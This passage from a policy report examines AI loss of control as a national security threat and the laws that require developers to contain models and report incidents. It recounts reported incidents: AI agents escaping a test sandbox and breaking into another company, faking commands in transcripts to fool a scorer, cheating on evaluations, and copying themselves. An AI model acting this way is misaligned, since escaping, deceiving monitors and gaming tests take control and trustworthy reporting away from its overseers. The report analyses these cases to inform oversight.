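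Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the assistant might need to produce the wrong answers, and withdraw two of them. The assistant may no longer add markings to the notes or use unmarked lines in a summary. This rules out all three wrong answers but still allows the right one.

The second restriction is difficult to enforce, though Pistillo and colleagues assume an agency can do it. The assistant still has to read the unmarked lines to suggest classifications for them. If the same model then writes the summary, only its own obedience prevents it from including what it has read. An agency could enforce the rule by using two separate copies of the model. The first would read everything and suggest markings, and the second would write the summary from a file containing only the lines marked secret or below. The summary might be less coherent because the second copy would lack some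 context, but a mistake by that copy could not reveal lines it had never seen.

The method also finds only the dangers that the test questions reveal. Pistillo and colleagues present it as an illustration and report no results from a real model. They acknowledge that tests can be unrealistic or incomplete and that models may recognise when they are being tested. A misaligned model might answer every question correctly and behave differently in real use, so the method should catch unintentional errors much better than deliberate ones.

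A single restricted assistant can still contribute to a larger failure. Stix and colleagues recommend checking whether a fault could spread through connected systems, including ones that do not use AI. For example, an error in an intelligence summary might pass into a threat assessment and then into a recommendation to a commander, without any system exceeding its permissions. Testing each system separately would not reveal how the error could spread between them.

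### Mistaking an accident for an attack

An uncontrolled system could also cause a crisis between states without doing much damage itself. CNAS (2018) warned years before the escapes that AI systems, computer viruses or pathogens that other countries release by accident "could become as much our problem as theirs". A government under attack has to decide how to respond before it knows whether anyone intended it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which raises the risk of escalation between great powers.

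The break-in at Hugging Face shows how long it can take to identify the source of an intrusion, even when nobody is trying to start a conflict. About nine days passed between the start of the intrusion and when OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible. For most of that time, OpenAI could have sincerely denied involvement. The two companies were on good terms and could compare records. Two hostile governments might be unwilling to share theirs, and they might have hours instead of days. Such an accident could begin in more than one country. According to Hermes, *Sovereign Agents* also mentions reported escapes at the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba.

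A denial would not help much, because a guilty government would issue one too. The rule for updating a probability on new evidence shows why:

new odds of an accident = old odds × P(evidence if accident) / P(evidence if attack)

Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that an attack was an accident, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the accused government would deny responsibility in either case, its denial does not change the odds. But suppose it also shuts down the model and hands over its logs. If 80 per cent of governments would do this after an accident but only 10 per cent after a deliberate attack, this response is eight times as likely after an accident. The odds rise to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47 per cent. The percentages are invented, but they show why evidence that a guilty government would be reluctant to provide should change officials' estimate much more than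 a statement does.

Even an innocent government might refuse to share such logs, because they could reveal what a company's models can do and which flaws they exploit. Agreeing in advance on what each side would show the other, and through whom, would help. In 2018, CNAS called for agreed reporting systems and common contingency plans. But a state that attacked deliberately could abuse these arrangements by blaming an escaped AI system and offering doctored logs.

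The most dangerous target would be a network connected to a country's nuclear forces. The country's leaders might mistake an intrusion for the first stage of a larger attack and have very little time to find out otherwise. None of the 2026 incidents came close to this. The risk is an inference from how slowly people identify attackers and how quickly they might have to respond. States might also threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects to prevent such accidents, but those threats could make an accident even easier to mistake for sabotage.

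### Dependence that rules out withdrawal

Hendrycks and colleagues describe another way to lose control, in which no system escapes or attacks anything. Companies that let AI make decisions outpace their competitors, who then do the same. Business then moves so fast that people need more AI to keep up. Over time people lose the skills to do the work themselves, and turning the systems off becomes about as practical as turning off the electricity grid. Armed forces face the same pressure, because a force without AI might lose to one that has it.

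*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, shows this pressure in defence policy. It argues that the American military staff system, which follows a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, is too slow to compete with China. Smaller staffs with AI, it says, could cut the time for some decisions from days to minutes. This may well be good military advice, but if commanders come to rely on making decisions in minutes and the officers who used to do the work have left, they cannot go back to the old system in the middle of a war.

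People authorise each of these changes, so dependence alone is not loss of control in the sense of a system acting outside its limits. It makes a later fault much harder to correct. Suppose that officials suspect a serious fault in a system. Let q be the probability that the fault is real, H the harm it would do and C the cost of switching the system off. Looking only at cost, they should switch it off if

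q × H > C

If a suspected fault in an AI system would do $1 billion of harm and switching the system off costs $10 million, switching it off makes sense if the fault is at least 1 per cent likely. Growing dependence on the system can raise that cost without the system becoming any more capable or hostile. At $500 million, the fault must be at least 50 per cent likely to justify switching off. Above $1 billion, living with the fault is cheaper even if it is certain.

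Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social, economic and official decisions. But their warning scale relies largely on observed behaviour and incidents, and growing dependence on AI may produce no incidents until something fails. A better warning sign would be how long an organisation could carry on without its AI systems.

The America First Policy Institute wrote in May 2026 that many government agencies were delaying the use of AI agents because the autonomy that makes agents useful also makes them hard to control. The institute regards the delay as a problem to solve, and better security would remove much of the reason for it. This caution may therefore only postpone governments' dependence on AI.

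Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a single fault could set off a loss of control. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving, and economic and strategic pressure to put AI into more critical work. Because nobody can rule out every fault forever, they conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely. They give no probabilities or dates, and their argument is weaker if governments can reverse, not just slow, their growing dependence on AI.

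They propose using emergency plans, limits on what systems can do and constant monitoring to prevent the trigger from causing harm, which they call holding the vulnerability in "perennial suspension". A government could also reduce the vulnerability itself by running an important service without AI for a day each year, finding out what stops working, and retaining enough trained people to continue for longer. This would mean paying staff to stay competent at work that a machine normally does faster, when much of the money that governments hope to save with AI would come from no longer employing such staff.

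## How high loss of control should rank among security threats

Keeping trained staff in reserve leaves a government with less to spend on missile defence, border guards or vaccines. How much it should give up depends on how loss of control compares with other dangers, and on whether the security services should handle it.

### Three tests

A risk is a national security matter, and not just a safety problem, when it meets three conditions. It could harm a whole country, not only a company and its customers. Waiting for ordinary lawmaking would be dangerous. And dealing with it takes powers that companies and ordinary regulators lack, such as gathering intelligence abroad, stopping a company's work overnight or negotiating with a hostile government. Road accidents kill about 40,000 Americans a year, which is enough to meet the first condition, but they don't meet the third because car makers,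 road engineers and traffic police can deal with them.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* summarises political scientists' standard account of how a problem comes to be labelled a security issue, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gave in 1998. Someone presents the problem as an urgent threat to survival and shows a readiness to set aside normal rules. If the audience accepts this, the government gains legitimacy for extraordinary measures. This can happen whether or not the threat is real, so the label is not evidence of danger.

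The 2026 escapes were well below the scale of a national-level event. Even the break-in at Hugging Face almost certainly cost far less than the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues set for one. The argument that loss of control could reach that scale depends on what a more capable system could do to a power grid, a military network or relations between nuclear powers. Governments prepare for other disasters that have never happened, but they usually understand the mechanism better. For example, physicists can calculate what a warhead would do to a city, but there is not yet a way to calculate whether an uncontrolled agent would survive long enough to do comparable harm.

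A threat's urgency depends on how long preparations take as well as how soon the harm might come. According to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), the models companies were using internally in early 2026 were about two months ahead of those they had released. Mahmood writes in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that open-weight models take another three months on average to catch up with the leaders. If both figures hold, a dangerous ability that first appears inside a company could be available to anyone about five months later, and nobody could recall it. Few legislatures pass a technical law that quickly, and secure buildings and chips take years.

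The test of powers gives a mixed result. Developers can isolate their own systems and an ordinary regulator can inspect them, but neither can search foreign servers for copies of a model or open a channel to a rival government that suspects an attack. The US government has also shown that it can act quickly against a company. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that government action made two of the country's most capable models, apparently the same two, unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month.

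The government had a strong power to order who may use a released product, but such an order would have done little about the July escape, because most of those agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

Loss of control therefore passes the test of urgency fairly clearly, at least for preparations that take years. It also passes the test of powers for responding to an escape, but much less clearly for preventing one. Its scale can still only be forecast.

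### The case for a high rank

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND gave a US Senate subcommittee written testimony titled *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He listed five ways AGI could endanger the country: a decisive new weapon, a shift in the balance of power, help for amateurs who want to build weapons, AI systems that act independently in world affairs, and a race so tense that it starts a war.

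Loss of control falls under the category of independent players. Mitre describes a system with advanced programming skills that escapes containment, acts across computer networks and makes far-reaching decisions on its own. If its aims differ from its operators', it may do harm that nobody intended. In the extreme case, pursuing those aims gives it a reason to resist being turned off. Mitre argues that the government should plan for AGI because it is plausible and its consequences would be so large, though he does not claim that any of this is certain.

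Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke out and acted on other people's networks, which was the first part of what Mitre described, but they did not stop OpenAI from turning them off. Mitre doesn't rank his five problems, and addressing one can make another harder to address. A country that hurries to build the decisive weapon first has less time to make sure it can control what it builds.

CNAS published its argument on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan call the escape a "warning shot". They reason that the same fault will do more damage in a more capable system, and that developers are improving capability faster than control. They also think the fault is common. METR had found cheating in at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks, and AISI had found that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to.

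These results are good evidence that models cheat on tests, but they don't show that control is falling further behind. Anthropic's later models were much less willing than Mythos 5 to do severe harm in simulations, which suggests the opposite. CNAS has a stronger case that the government can see little, because no public body oversees the models that companies use only internally. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research points out that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that hurt outsiders than incidents on their own systems, so the public may be seeing "the tip of the iceberg".

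Scanlon and Egan propose fairly modest remedies: more research on alignment, some oversight of internal models, better reporting and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main source of technical expertise on advanced AI. The centre gets about $10 million a year, while AISI gets about $88 million. Several think tanks recommend giving the centre between $59 million and $100 million. Even the highest figure would add only about the price of a modern fighter aircraft, so a government could rank the risk high without spending much on it. The remedies also need few emergency powers, so CNAS makes a stronger case for urgency than for exceptional powers.

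*When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), published by Just Security in September, bases its case for independent oversight on the claim that advanced AI has crossed a threshold from commercial software to something people view as a strategic national asset. A government that regards a model as an asset will want to guard the weights, which supports containment, but it may be slow to switch the model off, which weakens it. That risk is a good reason for the overseers to be independent of the agencies that use the model.

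### What officials say

The intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment, which serves as a rough ranking of threats. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard (2026) presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March 2026. Her statement covered migration, drug cartels, terrorism, missiles and hacking before AI. She gave figures for several of these threats. For example, she said the number of missiles that threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

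Gabbard addressed loss of control in part of one sentence, saying that it would be critical for humans to stay in control of how AI is used and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She gave no scenario or estimate of likelihood, then moved directly to China, which she called the most capable competitor in AI.

The agencies gave AI much more space in the 2026 assessment than in the previous two, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), but they mostly discussed how it changes the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. They also warned that autonomy in warfare needs careful engineering before armed forces adopt it widely. The assessment deals largely with adversaries, so an accident at an American company has no obvious place in it. It came out four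 months before OpenAI's disclosure, so it does not show how the agencies would rank loss of control now.

The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). This ranks the risk of falling behind a rival above at least some risk of losing control.

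Members of Congress took more interest after the disclosures, and a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing. Several state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, calls for a kill switch. It treats the escapes as a national security concern and adds that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. Both security agencies and prosecutors could therefore claim responsibility for such escapes.

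### What practitioners say

The best evidence on how security professionals rank the risk is a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, typically for about ten years. Each answered more than 70 questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to regulation, and could receive $150.

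The respondents were an informed group but may not represent the whole profession. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and then through those people's suggestions, so the sample probably included too many who already worried about AI. All of them were based in the United States, and everyone saw the possible answers in the same order. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

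When asked for the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72 per cent of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51 per cent. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third with 39 per cent each. Of these answers, ceding agency is the closest to loss of control, but it describes growing dependence on AI better than an escape.

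The order changes when the question is about a particular field, as these top answers show.

| Subject | Who answered | Danger that most people put in their top three | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security in general | All respondents | Misuse by adversaries | 72% |
| AI in the armed forces | All respondents | Decisions too fast for human command | 62% |
| AI in nuclear weapons systems | 42, mostly specialists | Wrong or ambiguous AI advice; too much trust in it under time pressure | 62% each |
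| AI-driven cyberattacks | 42, mostly specialists | Attacks faster than defenders can respond | 70% |

For military and nuclear systems, people worried most about whether their own side could stay in control. The nuclear specialists most feared an accident, such as a false warning that rushes leaders into launching. They ranked misuse as the top threat in general, but ranked failures of human control first within the systems that would do the most damage.

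The respondents also estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. This wide spread suggests that respondents imagined different events as well as disagreeing about the odds. If a few days of unauthorised activity counts, AI had already operated outside human control before the survey closed. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes the event as losing control with no way to regain it, which is far more serious. The release also wrongly reports that 33 per cent of respondents expected this to happen. A median of 33 per cent means that half of them put the chance at least that high.

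A separate question helps to show how much harm they expected. On the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26 per cent chose a figure of at least 10 per cent, but answers between 1 and 5 per cent were more typical. Take someone who puts loss of control at 33 per cent and catastrophe at 3 per cent. If L is loss of control and C is catastrophe, then

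P(C given L) ≤ P(C) / P(L) = 0.03 / 0.33 ≈ 0.09

so that person must think that at least ten in eleven losses of control would end without a catastrophe. The true figure would be higher still, since some of the 3 per cent must come from misuse. High estimates of loss of control are therefore compatible with a fairly low ranking for it.

The most widely quoted result is that, of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, 61 per cent put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. That is only about 34 of the 111 respondents.

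Hugging Face announced the break-in the day after the survey closed, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later. Mariami Tkeshelashvili has said the incidents would surely have influenced the results. They would probably have moved loss of control up the ranking, but only a second survey could show by how much.

### Misuse is nearer

Many security specialists would put misuse first because it is already happening. Gabbard told the Senate of a case in August 2025 in which hackers used an AI tool to extort money from governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious bodies. An uncontrolled system would also have to acquire a motive, which criminals and hostile states already have. Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute two months before the disclosures, built a national security strategy on this basis. The strategy, which mentions the possibility of a large-scale malfunction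 in only one sentence, aims to keep the government informed about AI, keep America ahead, deny the technology to adversaries and prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons.

Defences against misuse would also protect against part of the danger from loss of control, but checking customers' identities would not prevent a loss of control during a developer's own tests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* argues that policymakers can no longer treat AI risk as only a matter of deliberate misuse, and that rules triggered by a model's release will miss harm from models that companies use internally.

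A lower-ranked threat may also deserve the next dollar. The benefit of extra spending is

benefit = expected harm × share of the harm that the spending prevents

A government should consider how neglected a threat is as well as how large it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that misuse does $10 billion of expected harm a year and loss of control does $2 billion. Large programmes against misuse already exist, so another $100 million might prevent only 1 per cent of that harm, or $100 million a year. Hardly anyone has worked on the response to loss of control, so the same money might prevent 10 per cent of the harm there, or $200 million a year.

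### Defending against specific harms

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) object that safety researchers tend to regard a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself, because they assume that an endless list of harms would follow. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead identify the harms and defend against each one. They consider hacking the most urgent because agents can carry it out on their own. They also want defences against biological attack and the dangers of military AI.

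This is a sensible way to spend money on foreseen harms, but it works less well for unforeseen ones. Cutting off an agent's access or shutting it down stops it from doing either kind. Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They call for urgent investment in methods of controlling agents, and think extra money would achieve more there than in alignment. They therefore disagree with safety researchers less than it first appears, and the disagreement is about how much harm would follow if control failed.

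They also point out that rogue agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. If this pattern continues, society will get several small warnings before a disaster. However, people only hear about the agents that somebody catches. Anthropic's wide search of its own transcripts offers some reassurance, but it covered only one company.

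Kapoor and Narayanan admit two misjudgements that bear on the ranking: they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Defending against specific harms depends on knowing which abilities are coming, and they misjudged the speed of the one they now consider urgent. In their original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they also warned that drastic measures to control superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The escapes do not refute that warning, since ordinary precautions would have prevented them.

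### Whether talk of escape excuses companies

Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, thinks companies describe the escapes as something that happened to them. In The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), Siskind traces the July break-in to human decisions to turn down the models' safety limits for the test, design the sealed environment as it was, and give the agents a tool that could reach the internet. Siskind also asks why companies warn of human extinction while continuing to build the systems they say could cause it.

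Siskind's argument is right about responsibility, and the dispute over what failed in July has produced plenty of evidence for it. But who is to blame for a failure is a separate question from how dangerous it is. Operators' decisions contributed to the Chernobyl disaster, and governments across Europe still had to deal with the fallout. If anything, the argument strengthens the case for government action, because officials can regulate decisions, but it weakens the case for exceptional powers. If the cause is ordinary carelessness, inspections and fines may be enough to prevent such failures.

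The argument applies less well to a system with no responsible company behind it. If a copy of an open-weight model spread by itself from rented machines, investigators might never find the person who started it, and punishing that person would not stop the copies.

### Secrecy, racing and the power of the state

Some critics worry more about the effects of calling loss of control a security threat than about whether the risk is real. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of an arms race and of speculative threats to human existence has helped speed up military use of AI. It also argues that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, leaving armed forces with systems that would fail the standards long used for nuclear technology.

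The Pentagon's willingness to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed supports this, and it also shows security officials ranking loss of control low. A defence ministry that truly feared losing control of its own systems would have a reason to slow down. But a government cannot easily adopt only part of a security outlook. The officials who take charge of preventing an escape will often be the same people who worry about China, which is a more familiar concern.

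The state seems likely to gain more power over AI, whether or not that is wise. In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht predicts that once the danger is visible enough, those in power will drop their attachment to liberty and the free spread of technology, and will expect companies to ask permission first. He grants that they may have a duty to take control. RUSI suggests that the June directive against Anthropic could be an early step towards this. But the state is not always more cautious than AI companies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

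Secrecy would do the most direct damage to containment. Other developers could learn from the July escape because OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR published so much about it. If officials had classified the details, attackers would have learned less, but so would everyone who runs a sandbox. Governments can still be involved without secrecy. AISI, a government body, published its own incident report a week after stopping its runs.

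In aviation, crash investigators publish what they find, while intelligence agencies keep quiet about how they track hijackers. A government could likewise leave most containment failures to investigators who publish their findings, and reserve secrecy and emergency powers for an agent that nobody can stop or an intrusion that another state might mistake for an attack. Critics would reasonably object that emergency powers tend to spread beyond their original purpose, so the law would need to define those cases narrowly.

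### What would change the ranking

Much of the disagreement about scale is about whether an escaped system could survive without its developer. The case for ranking loss of control high would be far stronger if a copy kept itself running for weeks, on machines it had found and paid for or stolen, while competent people tried to remove it. The case would be weaker if the most capable models repeatedly failed to do this in tests with realistic defences and no prepared targets. Palisade Research's experiments fall between these two outcomes, because the agents copied themselves but the targets were easy.

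Kapoor and Narayanan's approach would look stronger if the next few incidents all caused kinds of harm that defenders had already listed, and the listed defences held. An agent that caused serious harm by a route nobody had prepared for would count heavily against it. So would evidence that companies had missed large incidents for months, because the approach relies on people noticing early warnings.

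Those who would leave prevention to companies and ordinary regulators are counting on known precautions becoming routine. Independent inspectors could test this within a year or so by checking whether developers detect a staged escape within hours and whether the staff on duty stop the run. If developers kept failing after clear warnings and real penalties, the case for stronger powers would improve. If they passed, loss of control would start to resemble other industrial hazards, at least until models improved enough to defeat the same precautions.

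Whether loss of control should be framed as a national security threat depends on how governments behave. Critics of that framing would have less to fear if officials published incident reports promptly and held military systems to the same containment rules as commercial ones. If officials instead classified the reports, exempted their own systems and used the new powers mainly against foreign customers or uncooperative companies, the critics would be proved right. The next Annual Threat Assessment will give a small early sign, because officials will have to decide whether an accident at an American laboratory belongs on a list made up mostly of foreign enemies.

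## Laws that require developers to contain and report

Officials learned of the July 2026 escape because Hugging Face and OpenAI voluntarily disclosed it. Three US states and the European Union have adopted rules that require developers to make some reports. Members of Congress have proposed further rules, including one that would require developers to keep an off switch.

### Who must do what

A law on containment must specify whom it binds, what they must do, which events they must report, who checks compliance, and the penalties for a breach. California did this first in SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in full in AGORA's copy, *California SB 53* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copy most of its definitions word for word. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois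 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared "core regulatory template".

All three laws bind "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. A start-up with a powerful model and few customers could therefore ignore the reporting duty without risking a fine.

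The three laws require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects. Several bear on containment, including how the developer protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The framework must also address the risk that a model gets around oversight. None of the laws prescribes a sandbox or requires a developer to be able to shut a model down.

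This approach turns the developer's own promises into legal duties. Developers can update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and their promises can cover details that few legislators would have thought to regulate, such as package servers. But a company risks little if its promises are vague. A prosecutor can check for two independent layers of network control more easily than for "appropriate isolation." New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it.

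California does not require anyone outside the company to check whether it follows its framework. New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor that has no financial interest in the company and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. However, the auditor judges whether the company follows the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

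In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which amendments cut from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

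The European Union's AI Act sets developers' duties, and signing the Code of Practice is one way to meet them. The Code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) requires developers to give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they put it on the market. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and state what conditions would make that justification no longer hold. It must also compare the developer's security with relevant standards, and the Code gives RAND's work on protecting weights as an example. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

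The US federal government relies on developers to cooperate. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August 2026. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order creates no duty to contain a model, report an incident or keep a shutdown switch, and it states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

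The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thinks the arrangement could still become "de facto compliance expectations". A developer that declined to take part might worry about its government contracts, for example. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that developers could do little to challenge a designation, because the tests are classified and the order does not define the standard. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a White House official said agencies had finished the framework on time, but the government had not published its wording by 6 August.

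### What counts as a reportable incident

None of the state laws defines loss of control. They require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
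- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

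These definitions mostly depend on how much harm has followed. If a model copied its weights to an unknown server, the developer might have nothing to report until somebody was hurt, unless the model had also deceived the developer. By then the copy could have made more copies. The duty to report would help containment much more if it began when the weights left the developer's control.

A press release from the office of Sen. Scott Wiener, who sponsored California's SB 53, makes the law's reporting requirement sound broader than it is. The release lists "loss of model control" among the incidents that developers must report but does not mention the injury requirement, so someone who had read only the release would expect the July escape to be reportable.

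The EU Code defines loss of control by whether people can still direct or stop a model, not by whether anyone is injured. Its reporting duty covers "serious incidents along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A model copying out its own weights can count as a cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt.

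The Code also requires far more information than California's reporting form, which covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. Signatories must also describe the chain of events, the harm and the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

### The July 2026 escape under each rule

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy judge that the escape probably fell below the reporting thresholds in all three state laws. The wording of the laws mostly supports that judgment, but the clause on deception leaves some doubt. The table also shows what New York and Illinois would have required if their laws had already been in force.

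| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Reportable? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Probably not | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Probably not | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
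| EU Code of Practice | Yes, but without enforcement powers | Probably | AI Office | Five days after awareness |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, but framework unfinished | No | Nobody | None |

The clauses on weights and on loss of control do not apply, because nobody is known to have been injured. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, so their conduct matches the definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below $1 billion. A lawyer might argue that any harm counts if the underlying risk could have been catastrophic, but that seems strained because the catastrophe did not happen.

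The deception clause more plausibly applies. METR found that some agents faked commands in their transcripts to fool the scorer, which was arguably an attempt to subvert monitoring. The exception for tests probably does not cover this, since ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the fakes METR found were small experiments, and that most of the agents ran on a model it never meant to release. An attorney general could reply that agents which hide their actions and break into another company are much closer to a billion-dollar attack than any seen before. Both positions are reasonable. The developer makes this judgement first, and any report it files is exempt from California's public records law, so the public may never learn how OpenAI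 interpreted the clause.

OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement on 20 July. If it did have to report, it would have had until 4 August in California and until 23 July in the other two states, which set a 72-hour limit. OpenAI made a public statement on 21 July, before both deadlines, although that does not replace a formal report. A short deadline would have made little difference, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

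New York and Illinois count the reporting deadline from when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This prevents a company from postponing the deadline by declining to draw an obvious conclusion. But the rule would probably not have required a report after the alert of 27 June, because the agents had not yet attacked another company.

The case for a report is stronger under the EU Code, which OpenAI has signed. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and a five-day reporting deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July. The Code may not cover a research model that OpenAI never put on the market, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers,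 so the Commission could not yet have imposed a fine in July.

California had another possible case against OpenAI, because it can penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework even if no one is harmed. If OpenAI's framework promised particular safeguards for internal testing, the attorney general could examine whether the shared server and the decision to let the June run continue broke those promises. That may be more practical than arguing about the definition of an incident.

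### Models that developers keep to themselves

The state laws require a public report on a model's risks only when the developer deploys it, which means making it available to a third party for use. OpenAI never had to publish one for its research model. The federal framework has a similar gap. Its 30-day window comes before a planned release, so a model that is never released might never enter it, however capable it is.

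The state laws do cover internal models in one way, by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. Amendments to SB 53 removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to the legislature's analysis. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it prevents outside researchers from pointing out what an assessment has missed. The schedule is also slow, given that a company may train and withdraw a model within a few months.

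Covino and colleagues want the government to clarify that the voluntary framework applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally, and CNAS makes a similar proposal. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) also argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". Reporting at that stage would warn officials before the most dangerous tests begin. It would also put some of a company's most valuable secrets in a government office, which would then need security comparable to the company's own.

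Covino and colleagues also suggest that Congress ask each company how often in the past year an internal agent acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those cases the company disclosed. These questions would be easy to ask and the answers quite revealing, provided the companies counted cases in the same way. Otherwise, a company that monitored its agents well would look worse than one that barely checked them.

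### Who can check

A government needs people who can tell whether a developer's report is accurate. In the United States this job would fall mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If one specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's annual budget of about $10 million would pay for about 33 people, and the $88 million budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) would pay for about 290, with nothing left for computing time. According to CNAS, AISI has long-term funding commitments and priority access to more than $2 billion worth of national computing power.

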